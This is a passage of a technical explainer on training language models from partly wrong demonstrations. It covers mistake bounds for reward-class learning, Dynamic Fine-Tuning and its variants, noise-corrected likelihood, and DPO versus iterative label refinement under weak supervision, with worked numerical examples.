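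Two mistakes is the most the algorithm can make with four functions. To see why, consider the total weight in any round. Let G be the weight of the functions that accept the demonstration but reject the learner's answer, and L the weight of those that do the reverse. Let S be the weight of the functions that accept both. The learner chose the answer with the most support, so

L + S ≥ G + S

and therefore L ≥ G. Doubling adds G to the total, and elimination removes at least L. The total weight can't grow, so it never exceeds its starting value, |R|.

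The true function accepts every demonstration, so the algorithm never eliminates it. Its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the total:

2^M ≤ |R|, so M ≤ log₂|R|

With a million reward functions, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many prompts it sees and however many right answers they have.

Doubling is essential to this result. Without it, the learner would take a majority vote among the functions that fit the demonstrations so far. In ordinary classification, where each prompt has one right answer, every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining functions. But if a function can accept several answers, many false functions that accept the learner's wrong answer may also accept the demonstrated one, so they remain. Joshi and colleagues construct a case where every false function accepts 0 on every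 prompt, the right answer is always 1, and each demonstration eliminates only two functions. With a million functions, a majority vote could make nearly 500,000 mistakes.

To answer new prompts after training, the learner picks one of the m rounds at random and uses the weights from that round. Since new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, its expected error rate is at most log₂|R|/m. For a million functions and 10,000 demonstrations, that is 0.2%. If the learner can give k answers and needs only one to be right, a modified algorithm lowers the bound on mistakes from log₂|R| to log_{k+1}|R|, which allows at most nine mistakes for a million functions and three answers.

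The algorithm can succeed without identifying the reward. In the example with answers 0 and 1, it always answers 0, and both functions keep a weight of 1 forever. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) applies the method to a theoretical model of language generation and calls it surprising that a learner can limit its mistakes without ever finding out when it makes one.

### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

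A single wrong demonstration can make this version of the algorithm fail by permanently setting the true function's weight to 0. Joshi and colleagues therefore use a softer update for imperfect demonstrators, with a step size γ between 0 and 1. If every prompt has a right answer under every function, the binary version multiplies a function's weight by 1 − γ when the demonstration is wrong under that function and by 1 + γ when the learner's answer is wrong under it. If both are wrong, the algorithm applies both factors.

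The total weight still can't grow. Writing a = 1 if a function rejects the learner's answer and b = 1 if it rejects the demonstration, and 0 otherwise, its weight is multiplied by

(1 + γa)(1 − γb) = 1 + γ(a − b) − γ²ab

The learner's answer has the most support, so the functions that reject it have no more total weight than those that reject the demonstration. The middle term therefore adds up to zero or less over all the functions, and the last term is never positive. After M mistakes by the learner and K wrong demonstrations, the true function's weight gives

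(1 + γ)^M · (1 − γ)^K ≤ |R|

M ≤ [log|R| + K · log(1/(1 − γ))] / log(1 + γ)

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 demonstrations are wrong, there are a million reward functions, and γ = 0.1. The learner makes at most 2,355 mistakes, an error rate of 23.6% compared with the demonstrator's 20%. With a smaller γ, each wrong demonstration raises this maximum by closer to one mistake, but the algorithm rules out false functions more slowly.

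With a suitable γ, the amount by which the learned policy π̂ can fall short of the demonstrator is, up to constants and an allowance for unlucky samples,

J(q) − J(π̂) ≤ √(Δ · log|R| / m) + log|R| / m

Choosing γ requires an upper limit on Δ. A developer who doesn't know the error rate can use Δ = 1, but the guarantee is then weaker. For a million functions and 10,000 demonstrations, the right-hand side is about 0.1 percentage points if the demonstrator is perfect and 1.8 points if Δ is 0.2.

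The bound approaches zero as the number of demonstrations, m, grows, but it limits how far the learner's accuracy can fall below the demonstrator's, not below 100%. If 20% of the demonstrations are wrong, even unlimited data guarantee only 80% accuracy, though the learner may do better.

Running the softer algorithm on the opening example shows why. One candidate reward function accepts only A, and the other accepts only B. While the learner answers A, each B in the demonstrations shifts weight towards the function that accepts B, until the learner switches to B. The more frequent As then quickly shift the weight back. With γ = 0.1 and demonstrations in random order, the learner answers A in about 72% of rounds, and the share approaches 70% as γ gets smaller. The algorithm ends up copying the demonstrator's 70–30 split without estimating the demonstrator's distribution, because no other split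 is safe under both reward functions.

### Beating the demonstrator with prior knowledge

Joshi and colleagues' method resembles an older method for control problems that can, in some cases, guarantee an improvement on the demonstrator. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) assume that the reward is a weighted average of known features, such as a car's speed and whether it avoids collisions. The weights are unknown but can't be negative, so increasing one feature while the others stay fixed never lowers the reward.

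They treat learning as a game. The learner chooses a policy, and an opponent then chooses the weights that make the policy look worst relative to the demonstrator. The value of the game, v*, is the best improvement the learner can secure against every choice of weights. With enough demonstrations, the learned policy satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ J(q) + v* − η

where η is a small error. The value v* can't be negative, because the learner can always do at least as well as the demonstrator.

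In the opening example, v* is 0 because the learner's advantage is p − 0.7 if A is right and 0.7 − p if B is right, and the smaller of these is never above 0. Now suppose the demonstrator answers A 60% of the time, B 20% and a third answer, C, 20%, and that C is wrong under both candidate functions. Because the learner knows in advance that C is wrong, it can answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, which makes it 10 percentage points more accurate than the demonstrator whichever function is true.

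Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm in a simple driving simulator. One demonstrator drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and went off the road, averaging 2.23 collisions per second. The algorithm's driver went at medium speed and had no collisions. But the algorithm produced the same results with no demonstrator, so all the useful information was in the features. When another demonstrator drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, the algorithm kept the speed and reduced collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second.

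If developers don't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to be 0, and the algorithm is then guaranteed only to match the demonstrator.

| Method | Small set of | Loss relative to a perfect demonstrator | Loss relative to an imperfect demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (Foster and colleagues) | policies | log\|Π\|/m | √(Δ·log\|Π\|/m) + log\|Π\|/m |
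| Joshi and colleagues | reward functions | log\|R\|/m | √(Δ·log\|R\|/m) + log\|R\|/m |
| Syed and Schapire, with v* = 0 | reward functions | √(log\|R\|/m) | √(log\|R\|/m) |

The table leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The last row is Joshi and colleagues' adaptation of Syed and Schapire's older method to questions and answers, which treats each reward function as a feature. Joshi and colleagues' own algorithm also needs only one pass through the data, whereas the older method makes repeated passes.

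### Obstacles to using the algorithm on language models

The number of demonstrations in the guarantee grows with log|R|, but a direct implementation needs memory and computing time proportional to |R|. Even a reward function with ten 32-bit parameters has up to 2³²⁰, or about 10⁹⁶, possible settings, far too many to store a weight for each. The learner must also find the answer with the most support among all possible answers, which is hard when answers are long. Joshi and colleagues expect that simplified versions could be practical but leave them to future work.

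The guarantee is of little use for large networks. For a reward model with a billion parameters, log₂|R| can be as high as 32 billion, so the limit on mistakes is far larger than any realistic set of demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that parameter count is a crude measure of complexity. The bound for maximum likelihood has the same problem, since language models also have billions of parameters. Neither bound explains why a few thousand demonstrations are often enough for SFT, which is probably due in large part to pretraining.

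*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), a follow-up that looks for better measures of complexity, concludes that learnability from demonstrations depends on the overlaps between small groups of hypotheses about which answers are right. If a prompt can have at most ℓ right answers, the relevant groups contain up to ℓ + 1 hypotheses. For olympiad solutions, ℓ is enormous, so those groups may be too.

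The same paper finds that learning from demonstrations is unusually sensitive to whether the set of hypotheses contains the truth. In standard classification, where each example has one right answer, a set that is learnable when it contains the truth is also learnable when it does not, meaning the learner can do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the set. When each demonstration shows one of several right answers, some sets are learnable only if they contain the truth. A practical reward class would almost certainly be only approximately correct, so Joshi and colleagues' guarantee might not apply to it.

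Pretraining produces a policy, not a reward class (a set of candidate rules for judging answers). Joshi and colleagues also leave open how to build a suitable reward class from a pretrained model, and whether training with it would beat ordinary SFT.

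## Can training discount wrong demonstrations without being told which they are?

A training rule can discount wrong demonstrations without labels, but only by assuming something about what errors look like. The usual assumption is that the model assigns lower probability to wrong answers than to right ones, so the rule gives less weight to demonstrations with very low probability. This works when errors are scattered and the pretrained model already knows the task fairly well. It can make results worse when many demonstrations share an error or when the subject is new to the model. Several methods of this kind have raised mathematics scores substantially, but their main experiments didn't use demonstrations known to be wrong, and much of the gain seems to have other causes.

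### Modelling the errors

Suppose a developer believes that a share ε of the demonstrations are errors from some distribution n(y|x), and that the rest come from the policy the model should learn. Training then maximises the likelihood of the mixture:

Σ_y q(y|x) · log[(1 − ε)·π(y|x) + ε·n(y|x)]

Differentiating the logarithm, and writing ∇π as π · ∇log π, gives

Σ_y q(y|x) · w(y) · ∇log π(y|x), with

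w(y) = (1 − ε)·π(y|x) / [(1 − ε)·π(y|x) + ε·n(y|x)]

This is the SFT gradient with an extra weight w between 0 and 1. If the error model is right, then by Bayes' rule w is the probability that the demonstration came from π rather than n. With ε = 0.2 and n = 0.01, an answer to which the model gives probability 0.1 has a weight of 0.98, and an answer with probability 0.001 has a weight of 0.29.

The mixture also caps the loss on each demonstration at −log(0.2 × 0.01), or 6.2, whereas the SFT loss grows without limit as π approaches 0. Training can therefore leave an odd answer improbable if fitting it would make many other answers less probable. But fitting the odd answer still lowers its loss, to 0.22 at π = 1, and its weight rises towards 1 as π increases. A model large enough to memorise each demonstration separately will still learn the errors if training runs long enough.

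With unlimited data, the best policy makes the mixture equal to q, which means

π = (q − ε·n) / (1 − ε)

as long as this is never negative. The result depends heavily on n. Of the two earlier datasets that were 60% correct, one had four scattered errors at 0.1 each and the other had a shared error at 0.4. If the developer sets ε to 0.4 and assumes that errors fall evenly on all the answers in the data, accuracy rises to 87% with scattered errors and falls to 50% with the shared one. The correction subtracts the same amount from every answer, which hurts rare answers most, right or wrong.

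The demonstrations can't show whether n is correct. In the earlier example with 70% A and 30% B, the mixture fits the data perfectly whether we assume every B is an error or every A is. The first assumption leads to a policy that always answers A, and the second leads to one that always answers B.

Researchers in classification developed this kind of correction before it was applied to language models. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites *Learning with noisy labels* and *Making deep neural networks robust to label noise*, among other works. A common form uses a table of how often each true label is recorded as each possible label. If an error is equally likely to produce any of K labels, the corrected probability of a label is (1 − ε)·π + ε/K, which is the mixture with n = 1/K.

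An image classifier may have only ten labels, so a developer may be able to estimate the table. A language model has a practically unlimited number of possible answers. A correct 200-token solution may have a probability below one in a billion, so setting n = 0.01 would give it a weight of practically zero. The developer would instead need a language model of typical mistakes to supply n. Applying the mixture to single tokens doesn't avoid the problem. Spreading n evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives n = 0.00001 for each, and a token with π = 0.001 keeps a weight of 0.998. That error model would discount random characters but barely reduce the weight of a plausible wrong digit.

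### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues designed Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) to cancel the 1/π factor in the SFT gradient. DFT needs neither ε nor n. It multiplies the loss by the probability the model assigns to the demonstration, and treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. For the mixture, the weights in the table use ε = 0.2 and n = 0.01.

| Model's probability of the demonstration | Weight in SFT | Weight in the mixture | Weight in DFT |
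|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.001 |

DFT weights every answer in proportion to π, while the mixture does so only for improbable answers, and only roughly. DFT therefore discounts a right answer with unusual wording much more than the mixture does.

If the weight applies to whole answers, the gradient is π · ∇log π, or ∇π, and DFT maximises

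Σ_y q(y|x) · π(y|x)

This sum is an average of the shares q, weighted by π, so it can't exceed the largest share, which a policy reaches by always giving the most common answer. On the two datasets that are 60% correct, DFT's best policy is therefore 100% correct with scattered errors and 0% correct with the shared error. Sampling from an SFT model at a temperature near 0 gives the same result, but DFT makes the change permanent.

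The published method applies the weight to each token instead. Wu and colleagues tried whole-answer weights on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but the probabilities were so small that the model learned almost nothing, with an average score of 15.8% after training and 15.9% before. With token weights, the best policy picks the most common next token at each point, which can change which answer the policy gives, as happened with token-level temperature.

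Wu and colleagues describe DFT's reward as 1 for every demonstration, so a wrong demonstration counts as fully correct. Any discount on errors comes from the low probability the model assigns to them.

### Do DFT's gains come from discounting errors?

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. DFT also beat SFT on average with the other four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 6.3% after SFT and 11.0% after DFT.

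Wu and colleagues did not report a test of DFT with deliberately wrong demonstrations. They suggested only as an intuition that DFT resists noisy data, and compared it to a 2020 method by Sasaki and Yamashina that weights demonstrations by an earlier policy's confidence in them. Their NuminaMath data probably contained errors, but they didn't measure how many or check whether DFT gave them less weight.

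Two of their other experiments suggest that most of DFT's gain comes from something other than discounting wrong demonstrations. One used about 45,000 reasoning traces from which other researchers had removed answers that failed an automatic check. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 29.2% with SFT on these traces and 38.2% with DFT. In the other, the model trained on about 140,000 of its own answers that had passed a check, reaching 24.0% with filtered fine-tuning and 35.4% with DFT. DFT's lead was 9.0 and 11.5 percentage points on checked answers, compared with 13.6 on unchecked ones. The datasets also differed in style and size, and the checks covered only final answers, but DFT still had a clear advantage after most wrong answers were removed.

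Wu and colleagues found that the tokens DFT leaves at low probability after training are mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. A demonstrator could often have used a different word or mark there without making the solution wrong. This also suggests that DFT trains the model less to copy such choices, which may be useful but doesn't identify mistakes.

### Importance-weighted SFT

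Qin and Springenberg also change the weights during training, but they assume that a filter has already removed the bad demonstrations. Their importance-weighted SFT multiplies each accepted demonstration's log-probability by a(y)/μ(y), where μ is the distribution that produced the data and a is a distribution that follows the current policy, π. It does this to keep the lower bound on accuracy tight as π moves away from μ. The bound becomes exact as a approaches π, but the weights also become more extreme, so Qin and Springenberg limit them.

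If a is exactly the current policy, each round of training multiplies the probability of each answer by the chance that the filter accepts it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With the earlier verifier, which accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, an error rate of 30% falls to 8.7% after one round, 2.1% after two and 0.5% after three. These figures hold only if the verifier's mistakes are random and each answer appears many times. Without a filter, every answer is accepted and the policy doesn't change, so the weights can strengthen a verifier's judgement but can't replace it.

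Developers may not know μ. If they use the model before training, π_ref, instead, the weight becomes π/π_ref and the method resembles DFT. Applied to whole answers, the method favours the answer with the largest q/π_ref, which the log-ratio reward also ranks highest, even if that answer is wrong.

Qin and Springenberg report that importance-weighted SFT scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, higher than SFT on the same curated data. Wu and colleagues compared it with DFT using unfiltered NuminaMath solutions. It scored higher than DFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 39.6% to 37.2%, and lower on the other four models. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 30.3%, and Wu and colleagues report two DFT scores for the same setting, 31.6% and 30.7%. Since the DFT scores themselves differ by about one point, a gap of that size between the methods is weak evidence that either is better.

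### Why DFT can be unstable

DFT gives a large weight to demonstrations that start with a high probability. Training makes these demonstrations more probable, which raises their weight further, while demonstrations that start with low probabilities have less and less influence. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* identifies this feedback loop as the cause of DFT's instability. The model drifts from its starting point and learns from a shrinking part of the data.

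The paper's remedy, Anchored SFT, adds a penalty to the DFT loss:

λ · KL(π_ref‖π)

where π_ref is the model before fine-tuning and λ is usually 0.05. The penalty grows if the model stops giving answers that it used to give. In the table, each score is an average over several tests.

| Task and number of examples | Model | Before | SFT | DFT | Anchored SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 10,000 | LLaMA-2-7B | 31.4% | 33.4% | 29.2% | 42.0% |
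| Medicine, 100,000 | LLaMA-2-7B | 31.4% | 35.7% | 38.1% | 40.0% |
| Mathematics, 100,000 | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 19.2% | 26.0% | 30.5% |
| Code, 10,000 | LLaMA-2-7B | 20.3% | 26.4% | 19.8% | 27.0% |

DFT left the model worse than before training in two of the four settings, both with a fairly weak model and little data. With ten times as many medical examples, it overtook SFT. The anchor alone doesn't explain the improvement, because adding it to ordinary SFT gave only 31.0% on the smaller medical set. Keeping a second copy of the model for the penalty more than doubled memory use, though a version that trains only a small set of added parameters avoided most of that increase.

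An anchor doesn't identify errors either, but it keeps DFT from moving all the probability onto the most common answer. Suppose the model starts with equal probabilities for all the answers in each 60%-correct dataset. With whole-answer weights and λ = 0.05, the best policy is correct 92% of the time with scattered errors and 17% with the shared error, compared with 100% and 0% without the anchor.

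### Taking the weights from the pretrained model

Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, break the loop by calculating every weight once, from the model as it was before fine-tuning. The simpler of their two methods, PriFT-prob, uses the same weights as DFT at the start of training and then keeps them fixed. For whole answers, the objective for one prompt would be

Σ_y q(y|x) · π_ref(y|x) · log π(y|x)

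and the best policy is proportional to q · π_ref. The pretrained model's probability takes the place of a reward.

This rule can correct even a shared error if the pretrained model gives the right answers enough probability. In the dataset with three right answers at 0.2 each and a wrong one at 0.4, suppose the pretrained model gives each right answer a probability of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.1. The products are 0.06 for each right answer and 0.04 for the wrong one, so accuracy rises from 60% to 82%. But if the pretrained model gives the wrong answer 0.7 and each right one 0.1, accuracy falls to 18%. Language models often make the same mistakes, so when another model wrote the demonstrations, the pretrained model may well give the same wrong answers high probability.

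The reference has to be a model that has not learned from the demonstrations. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues also tried frozen references that had already had some DFT training on medical questions. Training the reference on only 2,000 examples made the weights it produced much less useful. This would be a particular problem with wrong demonstrations, because fine-tuning on errors makes a model assign higher probability to similar errors.

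The second method, PriFT-mass, selects tokens by how they rank among the alternatives. It adds up the probabilities of all tokens that are no more likely than the demonstrated one, and trains on the demonstrated token only if the total is at least 0.5. Suppose four possible tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the demonstration contains the second, the total is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 and the token is kept. If it contains the third, the total is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and the token is skipped. A reasonable choice can therefore keep its full weight even when probability is spread across many possible tokens.

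The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions.

| Training | Average accuracy per attempt | At least one right answer in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 64.1% |
| SFT | 23.5% | 55.5% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% |
| Anchored SFT | 35.9% | 60.9% |
| PriFT-prob | 39.7% | 68.6% |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7% | 69.6% |

DFT made a single attempt much more likely to succeed but slightly lowered the chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts. This is consistent with much of the gain coming from sharpening, since a sharper model repeats its most likely answer more often. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which puts an unsharpened SFT model at a disadvantage. Testing the SFT model at a lower temperature would show how much of DFT's lead remains. PriFT improved both measures, so sharpening explains its results less fully.

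### Comparing demonstrations with the model's own answers

Another way to learn more from demonstrations is to contrast them with answers the model writes. Li, Li and colleagues, whose 2024 work on inverse reinforcement learning came before DFT, have the model write its own answer ỹ to each prompt. One of their methods then follows

∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(ỹ|x)

where y is the demonstration. Each update makes the demonstration more probable and the model's own answer less so. The other method trains a separate reward model to score demonstrations above the model's answers, and then uses that reward for reinforcement learning. They say that these methods are robust to low-quality data.

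The mathematics gives little reason to expect this. If ỹ comes from the current model, the second term averages to zero, as it does for any model's own answers, leaving only the SFT gradient. In practice, ỹ comes from a slightly older version of the model, and a logistic function limits the size of the updates, as in DPO. But training can still settle only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, including the errors.

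Suppose the model answers 7 × 8 correctly 90% of the time and the demonstrator 80%. In 18% of pairs, the demonstration is wrong and the model's own answer is right, while the reverse is true in only 8%. The method always treats the demonstration as the better answer, so on balance it pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

Li, Li and colleagues' argument for robustness is stronger when rewards have a fixed ceiling, because a single demonstration then can't take all the probability, as in their example with three answers. But the ceiling limits right demonstrations as much as wrong ones.

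Their main experiments don't test the claim. One used the 10,000 replies that a reward model scored highest in a larger dataset, and the other used conversations from UltraChat, which they describe as high-quality. The gains were modest. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT improved from 59.5% to 61.0% on average across six tests. An earlier method called SPIN, which they show to be a special case of theirs, did equally well.

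### New knowledge also has a low probability

The most serious objection to all these weights is that a model assigns low probability to an answer both when the answer is wrong and when it contains something the model doesn't know. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that SFT corrects the model most strongly on these ambiguous tokens. Reducing the correction protects the model from errors but also limits what it learns from correct answers that are new to it.

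Whether discounting improbable demonstrations is worthwhile depends on how often they are wrong. Suppose 20% of demonstrations are wrong and the model assigns low probability to 90% of those. If it also assigns low probability to 5% of the correct ones, 82% of the improbable demonstrations are wrong, and discounting them makes sense. If the subject is new to the model and it assigns low probability to 60% of the correct ones, only 27% of the improbable demonstrations are wrong, so discounting them would mostly affect good examples.

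DFT can also be very slow to correct a confident mistake. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 99% of the time and the right answer 1%, while the demonstrations contain the right answer 60% of the time and that same wrong answer 10%. With a learning rate of 1 and one adjustable score per answer, the first DFT step raises the right answer's score by only 0.005, compared with 0.59 for SFT.

Wu and colleagues found this weakness themselves on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from search users. SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They recommend ordinary SFT for teaching new facts.

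In the medical experiments in *PriFT*, the model scored 31.4% before training. Training on only the half of the tokens with the lowest probability under the pretrained model raised the score to 35.7%, while training on the most probable half lowered it slightly to 30.6%. The improbable tokens evidently contained most of the useful information. But weighting all the tokens by their pretrained probability gave 35.8%, so the results don't support a simple rule favoring either probable or improbable tokens.

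One approach is to use the model's uncertainty as well as the probability of the demonstrated token. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.01. If the other 0.99 is spread evenly over 99 tokens, the model has no strong prediction, and the demonstration may teach it something new. If a single other token has all of the 0.99, the model confidently predicts that token instead, and the demonstration is more likely to be wrong. The entropy is 4.6 nats in the first case and 0.06 in the second. A method called EAFT therefore gives more weight to tokens where entropy is high.

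This distinction fails when the model is confidently wrong, which is when a correct demonstration would help most. It also made little difference in experiments by Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, where EAFT averaged 23.1% on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 23.5% for SFT.

Li, He and colleagues also point out that all these weights are zero or more, so they can at most make the model ignore a wrong token, not unlearn it. Their method, SCALE, first runs ordinary SFT and freezes the result. It then learns how much to strengthen, weaken or reverse SFT's changes for each token in each part of the network, choosing the settings that make the model's predictions least uncertain. SCALE averaged 43.6% on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about six points above DFT.

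SCALE uses no information about which answers are right. In the simplified two-answer case that Li, He and colleagues analyse, lowering uncertainty strengthens helpful changes only if the model already favours the right answer, and strengthens harmful ones if it favours the wrong answer.

A method with nearly the opposite rule also improves on SFT. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) has the model attempt each problem twice and weights the demonstration by the share of attempts that fail, so problems the model can't solve get the most weight. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.4% before training, 52.2% after SFT and 57.4% with these weights.

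Their method needs a verifier, and they cleaned the demonstrations beforehand. The method could do harm if the answer key came from flawed demonstrations. Suppose 20% of the demonstrations are wrong and the model solves every problem 80% of the time. A right demonstration would get an average weight of 0.2. A wrong one would get a weight near 1, because the model's correct answers wouldn't match the key. Wrong demonstrations would then have about 56% of the total weight.

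DFT gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, while Wen and colleagues give more weight to problems the model gets wrong. Both methods beat SFT on mathematics, so a higher score is weak evidence that a weighting rule has identified the errors in the demonstrations.

### Tests with known errors

A direct test would add known errors to a dataset, train without labels marking them, and compare how much weight the training rule gives to right and wrong demonstrations. It would need both scattered errors and errors that many demonstrations share, and some subjects the model doesn't know. The main experiments on DFT, Anchored SFT and PriFT used ordinary datasets with an unknown number of errors.

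*Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) compares training objectives theoretically for models of different ability, with an explicit rate of label noise. An objective that pushes harder on a label of a given probability helps more when the label is right and usually does more damage when it is wrong. So neither SFT nor a rule that favours probable answers should be best for every model and dataset.

In the closest experiment, Burns and colleagues trained large models on smaller models' labels and reinforced the large models' own predictions. Favoring the large model's predictions over the labels helped when that model was much more capable than its supervisor, as the calculation with improbable demonstrations would suggest. However, the tasks were questions with two possible labels, not long written answers.

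How the model's answers change during training may be more informative than a single probability. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) studies training in which some recorded answers are wrong. Its analysis suggests that right answers become more common early in training even on the prompts with wrong recorded answers, because the model learns from the other prompts. The small model in the addition experiment followed the same pattern.

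The paper's method, Online Label Refinement, samples several answers to each prompt and tracks the most common one. If the same answer stays the most common over time and becomes steadily more frequent, the method replaces the recorded label with it. In theory, the chance of choosing a wrong replacement falls exponentially with the number of samples, at a rate that depends on how much more often the model gives the right answer than any other. If the model has learned an error that it gives more often than the right answer, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the method could replace a correct label with that error.

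## How can a little outside feedback correct the demonstrations?

Outside feedback can replace some of the assumptions that training without labels depends on, even when the feedback is sparse or often mistaken. The feedback might be a choice between two answers, or scores for one in five demonstrations. Such feedback has improved models in several experiments, but the person or model giving it is least likely to catch mistakes they would also make.

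### Unreliable demonstrations and unreliable comparisons

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied supervisors who give both poor demonstrations and poor feedback. The researchers needed tasks with known answers to measure the damage, so they simulated such supervisors with small language models and people who had little time.

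In the simulation with small models, the researchers split each training set in half. They fine-tuned a small model on the reference answers in one half, then used it to write demonstrations for the prompts in the other half. They also trained a copy of the small model to choose the better of two answers. A larger model then learned from the small model's demonstrations and choices.

The experiments used mathematics problems from GSM8K, database questions from BIRD and instructions from SaferPaca. SaferPaca combines 9,500 general instructions with 500 about safety, including harmful requests that a model should refuse. The models had 2, 7 and 70 billion parameters (2B, 7B and 70B). On GSM8K, the 2B model supervised the 7B model, and the 7B model supervised the 70B model. The 2B model supervised the 70B model on BIRD and the 7B model on SaferPaca.

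After SFT, the larger model beat its supervisor in all four pairings, as in earlier work on weak-to-strong generalization. But it did much worse than the same model trained on reference answers. The BIRD result needs some caution because Zhu and Choi's audit found errors in over half of the reference queries in BIRD's training set, so the "reliable" demonstrations for that task were probably often wrong too.

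Ye and colleagues then continued training with DPO, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. When the small model chose the preferred answers, DPO improved the larger model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. With a perfect comparator on GSM8K, DPO improved a model that had learned from flawed demonstrations, so unreliable comparisons were a large part of the problem.

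### Why DPO struggled

DPO penalises movement away from a reference model, here the model after SFT, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the comparator prefers the right answer to the wrong one with probability c. Averaged over many comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest when

σ( β · log(π(right)/π_ref(right)) − β · log(π(wrong)/π_ref(wrong)) ) = c

Rearranging gives

π(right)/π(wrong) = [π_ref(right)/π_ref(wrong)] · (c/(1 − c))^{1/β}

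Suppose that after SFT, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer the other 60%. On some prompts the comparator prefers the right answer in 70% of comparisons, and on others it prefers the wrong answer in 70%. The table shows the model's resulting accuracy.

| Training | Comparator usually right | Comparator usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 3 | 47% | 33% |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 92% | 4% |
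| New SFT on the preferred answers | 70% | 30% |

If the comparator prefers an answer 70% of the time, a model trained with a small β will almost always give that answer, whether it is right or wrong. A large β limits the damage from bad comparisons but also keeps the model close to the mistakes it learned during SFT. The last row assumes that each comparison is between a right answer and a wrong one, and that a new model trains on the preferred answers. SFT copies the proportions in its data, so the new model neither exaggerates the comparator's preference nor stays close to the old model.

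The experimental results are consistent with this account. On GSM8K with perfect comparisons, a smaller β consistently gave better results. With unreliable comparisons, a small β lowered accuracy, and only a narrow range of larger values gave any improvement. Ye and colleagues attribute the decline to overoptimisation, in which a model is trained so far towards a flawed signal that its true performance falls.

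### Iterative label refinement

Their alternative, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses comparisons to change the demonstrations instead of the model. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two equal halves and fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model on each.
2. Have each copy answer the prompts in the half it has not seen. This is called cross-labelling.
3. Ask the comparator to choose between each current demonstration and the new answer.
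4. Replace the demonstration if the comparator prefers the new answer. At most 15% of the dataset changes in a round, starting with the choices about which the comparator is most confident.
5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the whole revised dataset.

The next round starts from the revised dataset. Cross-labelling matters because a model trained on a wrong demonstration may have memorised it, and would then generate the same mistake as its alternative. Because each new model is trained from the pretrained model, it can inherit the old model's errors only through demonstrations that are still wrong, not through its parameters. After one round on GSM8K, the ILR model had moved further from the first SFT model, measured by KL divergence, than the DPO models had.

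ILR requires three fine-tuning runs per round, two on half the data and one on all of it. It needs at most one comparison per prompt. By contrast, Ye and colleagues gave DPO three pairs per prompt in the simulation and kept the 15% in which the comparator was most confident. Without that selection, DPO's accuracy after one round was 32% instead of 36%.

### ILR's gains over DPO

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K when the 2-billion model supervised the 7-billion one.

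| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO on answers from cross-labelling | 36.2% | 35.6% | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| DPO on demonstrations against model answers | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |

The versions of DPO in the third and fourth rows use ILR's ways of obtaining answers to compare, but their accuracy still declined. ILR's advantage therefore seems to come from revising the data and retraining. cDPO, a variant designed for comparisons that are wrong at random, did only slightly better than ordinary DPO. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because a small model's errors are systematic.

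ILR led DPO by 3.8 percentage points after four rounds. It also beat DPO in the other three pairings, and its improvement on GSM8K was larger with the 70-billion-parameter model. But the experiments covered only DPO and its variants, and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model might be less affected by bad comparisons.

Ye and colleagues also tried replacing 15% of the demonstrations in each round without consulting a comparator. Performance fell on every task, even though the SFT models were more accurate than their supervisors on new prompts.

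### When replacement lowers the error rate

Suppose every prompt has a demonstration and a model-written alternative. Let b be the share of prompts where both are wrong, u the share where only the demonstration is wrong, and v the share where only the alternative is wrong. The error rates of the demonstrations and the alternatives are then

ε = b + u and ε_alt = b + v

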